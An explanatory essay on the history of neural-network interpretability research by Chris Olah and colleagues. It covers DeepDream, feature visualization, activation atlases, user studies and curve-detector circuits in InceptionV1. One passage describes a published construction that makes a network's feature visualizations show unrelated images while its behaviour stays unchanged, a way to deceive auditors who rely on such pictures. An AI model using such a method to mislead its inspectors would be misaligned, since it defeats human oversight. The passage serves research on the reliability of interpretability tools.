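# From DeepDream to Claude: Chris Olah's interpretability research at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic

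## What is this line of research, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute. Chris Olah and a small, changing group of colleagues have pursued it since 2015, first at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, then at OpenAI, and since 2021 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. They began with a network that sorts photographs into categories and later turned to the networks behind chatbots.

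This research is needed because of how people make neural networks. A programmer chooses each step of ordinary software, but a neural network is a fixed scheme of arithmetic plus a long list of numbers, the weights, which nobody chooses one by one. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) explain that engineers usually show the network millions of examples and gradually adjust its weights until it gives the classifications they want. Nobody plans what the weights come to compute along the way. For example, one much-studied image network contains neurons that respond to curved lines, although, as *Curve Detectors* points out, its training rewarded only the right category label for the whole picture. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, borrows Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

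A correct output reveals little about how a neural network produced it. Two networks can both label a photograph "dog", one based on the animal's face and the other on the lawn it is standing on. Anyone who has a network can print out every weight, but working out what the weights do is hard. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which consists of raw machine instructions.

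### Neurons, weights and activations

The group did its early work on InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built at Google for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, and returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". Its training set held about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The network has 22 layers with weights and roughly 6.8 million weights in all. The winning entry in the competition's classification task combined the predictions of seven such networks over many crops of each picture. Its error rate was 6.67%, where an error means that the right category was not among the top five guesses. A single network given one crop of each picture had an error rate of 10.07%,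 which is the more relevant figure here because the later research studies a single network.

A layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. To get it, multiply each activation $x_i$ from the layer before by a weight $w_i$, add up the products, add a constant $b$ (the bias), and replace the result with zero if it is negative:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

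The last step, replacing negative numbers with zero, is called ReLU. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has three inputs: a wheel detector (weight 0.8), a car-window detector (weight 0.4) and a fur detector (weight −1.0), with a bias of −0.5. On a picture of a car, the inputs might have activations of 2.0, 1.0 and 0, so the neuron's activation is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. On a picture of a dog, the inputs might be 0, 0.5 and 3.0. The sum is then 0 + 0.2 − 3.0 − 0.5 = −3.3, which ReLU turns into 0. Positive weights excite the neuron and negative weights inhibit it. You can tell from the weights that this neuron is a crude car detector, but only if you know what the three inputs detect.

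Image networks also use convolution, which means they apply the same weights at every position. The layer mixed3a of InceptionV1 has 256 activations at each position in a 28 by 28 grid, about 200,000 in total, but because the weights are shared, it has only 256 distinct neurons. Researchers call each of these a channel, and in what follows "neuron" usually means the channel. Two neurons in successive layers are connected by a small grid of weights instead of a single weight. The grid is up to 5 by 5 in this network, with one weight for each relative position, so a neuron's response can depend on where a feature appears. For example, a car detector in the layer mixed4c is excited by windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom.

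Each main layer of InceptionV1 runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters in parallel with a pooling step, which keeps only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, and then joins their outputs. In the layer mixed3a, these four branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 neurons, for a total of 256. To save computation, a 1×1 filter reduces the previous layer to fewer channels before the 3×3 and 5×5 filters act on it.

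InceptionV1 can do something difficult, yet it has only around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a small group to study one by one. Only 1,056 of them are in the first five layers. The model is old by current standards, but researchers still use it to test methods. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a long list of learned features) and found curve detectors that people had missed when examining one neuron at a time. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) used the same tool on the later layers to study how particular kinds of feature are concentrated in particular branches.

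### Features, circuits and polysemantic neurons

The field's vocabulary comes largely from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). *Zoom In* defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a single number, and proposes that the features inside a network are directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If a layer has two neurons, and their activations on an input are 3 and 1, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the individual neurons. The paper calls a feature meaningful when it responds to a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

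Olah and colleagues claimed that networks consist mostly of meaningful features, but labelled the claim speculative. Sceptics at the time thought that image networks relied mainly on texture or on patterns imperceptible to people, and that researchers had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. The group's *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that directions picked at random often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons did, and says that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Much of the later work was on how to find them.

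A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, the car detector, its window and wheel inputs, and the weights between them make up a circuit. The circuits that the group studied usually had fewer than a dozen features, which is small enough for an explanation to be specific and testable. Olah and colleagues say that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights change. But if the features are mislabeled, the explanation will be wrong too.

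Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things with no evident relation to each other, make a network harder to interpret. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images built to excite the neuron show feline eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items, which suggests that it isn't detecting a property they share, such as a shape. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them matter. The group's favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. Neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, so finding one does not prove the hypothesis.

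### Pictures of neurons before 2015

Olah's group did not invent the idea of visualizing what a neuron responds to. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, had already given it a general form, which they named activation maximization. The method keeps the trained weights $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the input $x$ instead, in search of

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

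where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $j$. The condition $\|x\| = \rho$ holds the overall size of the input constant, since otherwise the search could often raise the activation simply by making the pixels more intense. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, computed how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, moved the image a step in the direction of increase, rescaled it, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising. Their networks were tiny by later standards, with three hidden layers that they had trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or on 12-by-12 patches of natural photographs. For each neuron they tried nine random starting points. Most led to roughly the same picture, which surprised them, because nothing in the mathematics guarantees a single answer.

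Erhan and colleagues compared this with a method from Lee and colleagues (2008), who had described a second-layer neuron by combining the first-layer filters to which it had the strongest weights. This method is an early relative of circuit analysis. Erhan and colleagues objected that a picture made from only the largest weights can mislead, and that the method skips the nonlinear step between layers. Both objections are also relevant to the later circuits work. Olah and colleagues acknowledge a long tail of small weights that they do not understand, and they leave out the ReLU between InceptionV1's squeezing filter and the larger filter after it when they multiply the two into one set of weights.

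Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took activation maximization to a network that they had trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They looked for the image $I$ that maximizes

$$S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2$$

where $S_c$ is the network's score for category $c$ and the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. They used the raw score and not the final probability, because a search can raise the probability of "goose" by making every other category less likely, without putting anything goose-like in the picture. The same paper introduced saliency maps, which answer a different question: in one given photograph, which pixels would change the score most if someone altered them slightly? Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for that year's winner, but their network had trained on labels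 alone, with no information about where in a picture the object was.

A month earlier, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had started from real photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They ran a photograph through the network, picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and then ran the layers approximately in reverse, back to pixels. Max pooling discards information, so they recorded the position of each maximum on the forward pass and used it on the reverse pass. The result is a partial reconstruction of the photograph that shows the structure behind the chosen activation. For each neuron, they showed the nine strongest cases. Neurons in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, some in the fourth to dog faces, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The photographs that most strongly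 activated one fifth-layer neuron seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus criticized activation maximization because it needs a careful starting point and doesn't show how much variation a neuron tolerates. The first criticism seems at odds with Erhan's results from nine starting points, though Erhan's networks were far smaller. Simonyan and colleagues showed that Zeiler and Fergus's reverse pass is the same as computing a gradient, except in how it handles ReLU, so the two methods are more similar than they look.

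Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs and watched how the network's output changed. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the network classified the photograph, which also contained a ball, as "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active fifth-layer neuron responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The car example shows that a researcher can have a good picture of what a neuron responds to and still know little about what the network does with that information.

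### From Google Brain to Anthropic

The Google stage runs from 2015 to 2018. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism*, which cited earlier visualization work, on 18 June 2015, when Olah was an intern. Two weeks later they released the code under the name DeepDream. The main publication of this stage, *Feature Visualization* (7 November 2017), made activation maximization a dependable tool for a large image network and credited Erhan and colleagues with the core idea. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, March 2018) announced Lucid, a software library for making such pictures that others could use.

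From 2018 to 2020, Olah's group at OpenAI, called Clarity, moved from studying neurons to studying the connections between them. Olah had begun trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. *Zoom In*, the main publication of this stage, appeared in the online journal *Distill* on 10 March 2020 and opened a series of short articles on circuits in InceptionV1. Besides making claims about features and circuits, it proposed that similar ones form in different networks, though the authors admitted they had only anecdotal evidence for this.

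The Anthropic stage began in 2021, and its founding publication, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, appeared on 22 December that year. The research now focused on the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer starts by turning each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. Every layer takes its input from this list, called the residual stream, and adds its output back in. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers contain neurons much like those described above and work on each token separately. At the end, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

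The scale and the wiring were also new. Elhage and colleagues report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers, and that the streams of large models hold tens of thousands of numbers per token. In InceptionV1, a neuron's weights connect it to the layer just before, but in a transformer, what one layer adds to the stream is available to every later layer, so a connection can span dozens of layers.

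## How did the Google researchers make pictures of what a neuron detects?

Activation maximization, the search for an input that makes a chosen part of a network respond as strongly as possible, had existed for six years when Google's researchers took it up. In *Inceptionism*, the June 2015 post behind DeepDream, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and gradually changed the pixels to raise a network's score for a category such as "banana". This worked badly until they required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. A network learns only from photographs, so training doesn't control its response to the vast number of possible images that look nothing like one. Without the constraint, the search can find a high-scoring image that no person would call a banana.

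Mordvintsev and colleagues thought that such images could help people check whether a network had learned the right features. Their images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. An accuracy score would not reveal this problem if the test photographs had arms too. The images show only that arms raise the dumbbell score. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report whether the network failed on dumbbells lying by themselves, so it may have been able to recognize them without an arm.

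The psychedelic pictures that made DeepDream famous came from a different objective. The researchers took an ordinary photograph, chose a layer, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already detected in it. In the notation of *Feature Visualization*, the quantity to maximize is the sum of the layer's squared activations,

$$\sum_{i,j,k} a_{ijk}(x)^2$$

where $a_{ijk}(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ at position $(i,j)$ on image $x$. The squaring matters because the slope of $a^2$ is proportional to $a$. A neuron with an activation of 3 therefore has three times as much influence on the next change to the image as an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1, and a silent neuron has none. A patch of cloud that weakly activates a bird detector becomes a little more birdlike, which activates the detector more strongly, and so on until a detailed bird appears.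 Lower layers produced strokes and ornamental patterns. Higher layers produced whole objects, mostly animals, because the training photographs mostly showed animals.

DeepDream gives a rough idea of how complex a layer's features are. But each picture depends on hundreds of neurons and on the starting photograph, so it is a poor guide to what any one neuron detects.

### Making a picture of one neuron

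Two years later, *Feature Visualization* applied the search to single neurons in InceptionV1. Take neuron 143 in the layer mixed4a. The search maximizes its average activation over all $N$ positions:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x), \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}(x)$$

As in the method of Erhan and colleagues, the search starts from random noise and repeatedly moves every pixel in the direction that raises $f$:

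$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that brightening one pixel by 0.01 would raise the average activation by 0.002. The slope for that pixel is 0.2, and with a step size $\eta$ of 0.05 the pixel gets brighter by 0.01. The computer adjusts every other pixel by the same rule, then recalculates all the slopes for the new image.

Thousands of such steps mostly produce noise instead of the expected picture of what neuron 143 detects. The image fills with fine, meaningless patterns to which the neuron responds strongly. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to the network's design. Some of its filters and pooling steps move across the image several pixels at a time, so they cover some pixels more often than others. The pixels covered more often get larger slopes, and the updates create a checkerboard pattern in the image. The noisy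 patterns also seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. The group did not claim to understand the noise fully.

The most direct way to reduce the noise is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or to blur the image a little at every step. Both methods suppress fine detail, which includes real edges as well as noise. A filter that blurs everything except edges helps slightly.

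Random transformations are simple but work surprisingly well. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount. Moving the image by a few pixels disrupts noise patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid, but leaves features such as fur recognizable.

Some researchers went further and trained a second network to generate natural-looking images, then searched only among its outputs. This approach, called a learned prior, gives the most realistic pictures, but they are hard to interpret because a viewer can't tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. For example, if the generator had learned from photographs that dumbbells come with arms, an arm in the picture wouldn't show that the classifier had learned the same thing.

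The main technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was to change the coordinates of the search. The group searched over the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values. Any image is a sum of such patterns (its Fourier representation), from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. The broad patterns are much stronger in natural photographs, so the group rescaled the patterns to give all frequencies equal energy. A step of a given size then changes the broad patterns a lot and the fine ones only a little. A pixel's red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together, so the group measured that correlation in the training photographs and removed it.

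New coordinates should in principle change only the route of the search and not which images are best, but the pictures looked quite different and much better. The group could not say whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or also steered it towards a particular kind of picture. There was evidence for both. The search was still improving after very many steps, which suggests it had simply been slow. But the new coordinates also seemed to reduce the noise when every other remedy was off. The question matters because if the picture depends on the coordinates, some of what a viewer sees comes from the method and not from the neuron.

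The final recipe ran for 2,560 steps. In each one, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

For neuron 143, this recipe gave a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges, which looks like the top of a dog's head. A single picture shows only one way to excite a neuron, however, so the group also made several pictures at once and rewarded them for being different. For each picture $p$, they computed a table $G_p$ with an entry for every pair of neurons $k$ and $l$ in a layer:

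$$G_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} a_{ijk}\,a_{ijl}$$

An entry is large when the two neurons respond strongly in the same places, so the table records the mix of textures in a picture but not where they are. The search then maximizes the activations together with a diversity term

$$C = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q\neq p} \cos(G_p, G_q)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two tables, each written out as one long list of numbers. Activations are never negative here, so each cosine is between 0 and 1. Two pictures with the same mix of textures lower the total by 2, since the sum counts each pair in both orders, and two pictures with nothing in common don't lower it at all.

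With this term, some of the pictures for neuron 143 had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. This suggested that the neuron mostly responds to the texture of fur rather than to a dog's head. The group then looked at the photographs that activated the neuron, which broadly fitted this reading and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The same technique showed that neuron 9 in mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball, and it separated the cats from the cars in the polysemantic neuron 55 of mixed4e.

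The pressure to be different can also add things to a picture that have nothing to do with the neuron, such as stray eyes. And it doesn't always divide a neuron's inputs sensibly. For example, the pictures for the ball neuron did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls.

### From single neurons to whole layers

A picture of a neuron leaves open what the network does with it. Olah and Satyanarayan combined the pictures with attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to a result. Their estimate for neuron $k$ is its activation times the rate at which the result $s$ rises with that activation:

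$$a_k \times \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_k}$$

If a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 2.0, and the score $s$ for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, attribution assigns 0.6 points of the score to the detector. Researchers had mostly used attribution to link a network's output to individual pixels. Olah and Satyanarayan also applied it between hidden layers, so $s$ could be the activation of another neuron. A user could click on a floppy-ear detector and see pictures of the earlier neurons that excited it and the later ones it supported.

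The formula assumes that the rest of the network is linear. This is a good approximation between neighbouring layers but may be a poor one over many layers, where the effect of a floppy ear might depend on whether the network has also detected a snout. Olah and Satyanarayan acknowledged that many attribution methods were unreliable, but in their experience attribution to high-level features was more consistent than attribution to pixels.

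The other obstacle was quantity. For one photograph of standard size, the layer mixed4d has 528 neurons at each of 196 positions, which makes 103,488 activations. Olah and Satyanarayan arranged such activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each position and a column for each neuron, and approximated it by the product of two much smaller matrices with no negative entries:

$$A \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ describes a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and the matching column of $W$ shows where in the photograph that group is active. With six groups, 4,344 numbers replace the 103,488. Researchers more interested in why the network gave its answer can factorize the attributions instead of the activations. This was an early attempt to find better units than single neurons, but the groups have to be computed again for each photograph.

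Activation atlases, which came out in March 2019, were meant to give an overview of a whole layer across many photographs. Olah had moved to OpenAI by then, and Carter (2019) announced the work for Google as a collaboration with colleagues there. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1. From each they kept the activations of one layer at one random position, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. An algorithm called UMAP then placed the million lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the lists within each cell, and made a synthetic image for each average. To do this they searched for an image whose activations $h$ point in the same direction as the average $v$, by maximizing

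$$(h \cdot v)\,\cos(h, v)^n$$

The cosine factor penalizes images whose activations are large but point only roughly in the right direction. Finally, the researchers used attribution to label each cell with the category it most supported.

In the atlas for the layer mixed4c, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground, and beaches and water. Carter and colleagues also filtered the maps to compare two categories. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the images that favoured the shark resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. This suggested a way to fool the network, and when the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top classification became "great white shark", while a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

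The researchers tried ten of these patches on 1,000 photographs from the relevant category. The patches switched about two in five photographs to the intended wrong category, and about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also compared the patches with random noise to check whether a patch worked merely by covering the original object. The examples were hand-picked and came from one network, and patches that an algorithm designs to fool a network work far more reliably. Even so, this is better evidence than a picture that merely looks meaningful, because the researchers used the atlas to predict a specific mistake and the network then made it.

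The atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging can hide a feature that shares a cell with others. Its layout depends on the mapping algorithm's settings.

### Do the pictures help people predict what a neuron does?

*Feature Visualization* argued that synthetic images are useful because they separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, photographs that activate a fur detector usually show whole dogs. For several years, nobody measured whether people learned more from the synthetic images than from photographs.

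In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues in Tübingen tested how well images help people predict what activates a neuron. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. The images were either all synthetic, made with the 2017 method, or all photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the neuron strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

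In the first experiment, the ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. Their correct answers also came almost four seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. People who knew image networks well did no better than people who did not. Hand-picking neurons for their clear pictures, rather than choosing them at random, made no significant difference either, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually good.

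Six years later, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the neuron. Participants should have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another because they could still use the weakly activating images to rule out a wrong answer. The flaw inflates scores in the Tübingen design, but it can't explain the whole gap between photographs and synthetic images. In one condition of the second experiment, participants saw only one strongly activating image, and they still scored higher with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%).

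Another objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage in a test that uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that this is the right test because people want to understand how networks handle natural images. That is a good answer if the aim is to predict what a neuron responds to, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better at isolating what causes the response. Someone who sees nine photographs of dogs can correctly pick the photograph with a dog in it without knowing whether the neuron responds to the head or the fur.

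The same researchers took up that question in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), in which they thank Olah, among others, for comments that stimulated the study. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy still activated the neuron more. Someone who knows what causes the response should be able to tell which patch covers it. There were 50 online participants for each type of reference image. They were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, and 60% with no reference images.

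On this evidence, synthetic images help a little, but no more than photographs do. The test may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference, though. In one set of photographs, the researchers blurred everything except the most important patch, which nearly gives away the answer. Even those photographs did not help more than the other alternatives. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored about as well as the public.

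### Can the pictures mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raised a more basic problem: a network can behave normally on photographs while its feature visualizations show something unrelated. They proved the point by building such a network. Suppose that neuron $F$ in InceptionV1 responds to feathers and neuron $D$ to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that appears during feature visualization. With a large constant $k$, the rest of the wiring amounts to

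$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \quad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \quad A = B + C$$

On a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is zero and the new neuron $A$ copies the feather neuron. During feature visualization, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero and $A$ copies the doughnut neuron. Visualizing $A$ therefore produces a doughnut, even though $A$ responds to feathers in photographs. The trick works because visualization starts from noise and ends with an unnatural image, so the classifier can distinguish these images from photographs 99.49% of the time.

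Geirhos and colleagues used the circuit to shuffle the pictures for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and in another version to replace them with the Mona Lisa. Manipulating the entire layer barely changed the network's accuracy, which went from 69.146% to 68.744%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay inactive on every training image and activate only at the extreme activations that visualization produces. They used it to give all 512 neurons in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. A company could in theory use such methods to hide something from an auditor who relied on these pictures.

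Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1 when Olah's group studied it, so the next experiment is more relevant to their work. Geirhos and colleagues visualized the category neurons in its last layer, fed the pictures back into the network, and checked whether a picture for "cat" activated the same neurons in the earlier layers as real photographs of cats. They put the results on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The pictures scored about 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose in the last third.

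Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment supports this for the last layer, which they chose because researchers already know what its neurons are supposed to detect. Olah's group relied mostly on pictures of hidden neurons, many of them in early layers, where the network has done less processing of the image. Someone would have to repeat the test on those neurons to know whether the conclusion holds for them.

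The paper also gives a mathematical argument. Suppose a viewer knows exactly which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and the values of both. For neural networks in general, another function always exists that shares those images and values but behaves very differently in between. The viewer therefore can't be sure of predicting the neuron's response to a new photograph any better than by always guessing the midpoint. This means a feature visualization can't prove what a neuron detects, but it doesn't mean visualizations can't help people predict a neuron's response. People who had seen nine photographs predicted well in the Tübingen experiments, even though a handful of photographs doesn't determine a function either.

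Olah's group had never recommended that. *Feature Visualization* conceded that the method "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Olah and Satyanarayan added that they had checked their readings of neurons against photographs across the whole range of activations, and that a feature could be useful without being a perfect detector. Olah gave the fullest defence before the Tübingen studies, in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020). He used the example of neuron 409 in the layer mixed4b, which responds to photographs of dogs. The photographs alone can't show whether it detects heads, snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The synthetic image has a snout, eyes and fur in the right arrangement, which suggests that the neuron detects heads. Olah also used the pictures as "variable names", since a small picture of a dog's head is easier to remember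 than "4b:409". The group then tested its explanations in other ways, such as editing the network's weights and predicting what would go wrong.

This is close to what Geirhos and colleagues recommend, which is to use the pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other methods. The remaining dispute is about how closely the group followed that rule. In October 2026, a coauthor of the original circuits papers argued that the pictures had misled them about InceptionV1.

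Researchers still use the method, usually alongside others. Colin and colleagues showed their 377 participants a synthetic image together with nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. They also found that participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. Of the six image networks compared, participants felt surest about the features of DINOv2, a network from 2023, but were worst at pointing to where those features would appear in a new photograph.

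*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualization to the learned features of an image generator, with mixed results. For one feature, the method produced clear human figures at two of the three stages of image generation where the feature was most active, and plain images at the third. A common alternative, turning the feature up while the generator was running, mostly produced uniform grey-blue images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) returns to the old worry about constraints, arguing that hand-designed ones may introduce biases from outside the network. It proposes keeping the pictures natural with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, instead.

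The method has also spread to neuroscience. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used a neural network to predict activity in the human visual cortex and generated images to maximize the predicted response of chosen regions. They showed the images to people in a brain scanner to check that those regions responded.

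## How did OpenAI's Clarity team read algorithms from the weights between neurons?

A picture that strongly activates a neuron can suggest that the neuron detects curves, but it doesn't explain how the network detects them from pixels. That computation is in the weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared a neural network to a program full of lines such as "is_curve = ???", where the variables are neurons and the missing code is the weights.

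Researchers often inspect the weights in a network's first layer because they connect directly to pixels, whose meaning is already known. Deeper in the network, Clarity had to understand the neurons before it could interpret the weights between them. By Olah's count in 2020, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers.

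### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In* set out the programme in March 2020 as three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features to form circuits. The third, which the article calls universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues deliberately stated the claims strongly, citing the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of them, but the third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was badly wrong. The team thought bold claims were useful even if one turned out to be wrong. They also meant the claims partly as advice about how to study networks, which makes them harder to refute than purely factual claims.

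The team was most confident about features. After thousands of hours of looking at neurons, they believed that a typical neuron is understandable, and they considered the evidence for curve detectors "quite strong". For circuits they had several worked examples, mostly from InceptionV1. They had only anecdotes for universality, but their research would also suffer least if that claim were wrong. Researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if universality were true in its strongest form. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

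### Do the neurons really detect curves?

The team chose curve detectors as its test case because they are a small step beyond edge detectors, which almost everyone agrees exist. Curves are also easy to draw, and the detectors are close enough to the input for a person to trace every connection back to the pixels. Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 has ten of these neurons. They all respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

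*Curve Detectors* points out that people who disagree about whether a neuron "detects curves" may have different questions in mind. They may be asking whether the neuron responds to curves themselves or to something that usually accompanies them, whether it responds to many kinds of curve or only a few, whether it also has an unrelated second function, or whether the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

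Feature visualization helps show what causes a neuron to fire, because it changes an image only in ways that raise the neuron's activation. For these neurons it always produced curves, even when the team also rewarded variety in the images. This is good evidence that the neurons don't respond as strongly to something other than curves, but it is little help in predicting how they behave on ordinary photographs, where activations are rarely extreme.

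The team therefore studied one of the ten, neuron 379, across the ImageNet photographs. It is active in just 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, co-author Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into four categories: curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. His labels matched the activations well. Clear curves produced the strongest activations and imperfect curves weaker ones, while curves in the wrong orientation produced the most negative values before ReLU.

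Strong activations are very rare, however. When the neuron is active at all, it is usually only weakly active, and many of the images that weakly activated it had no curve according to Cammarata's labels. The team argued that weak activations matter less because they have less effect on later layers, and weighted each activation level $a$ by its size:

$$\text{share from curves} = \frac{\sum_a a\,p(a)\,P(\text{curve}\mid a)}{\sum_a a\,p(a)}$$

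Here $p(a)$ is how often the activation occurs and $P(\text{curve}\mid a)$ is the fraction of images at that activation that a person labelled as curves. In an invented example, if a neuron had an activation of 1 on 90 images and an activation of 20 on ten others, those ten images would contribute 200 of the total of 290. For neuron 379, curves and imperfect curves together contributed 55% of the total.

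That is a modest figure for a neuron that is supposed to detect only curves. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. They made pictures of what the neurons in the previous layer had contributed to the activation, and many showed faint curves in images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer trust his eyes. The pictures make labelling errors a plausible explanation, but the researchers who judged the pictures already believed that the neuron detected curves.

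Drawings gave the team more control. Some simple curves raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The team also drew angles to check whether the neuron would respond to any shape with the right slope. Angles activated it less than curves did, and the activation increased as the researchers rounded off the corner. But these detectors are fragile, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

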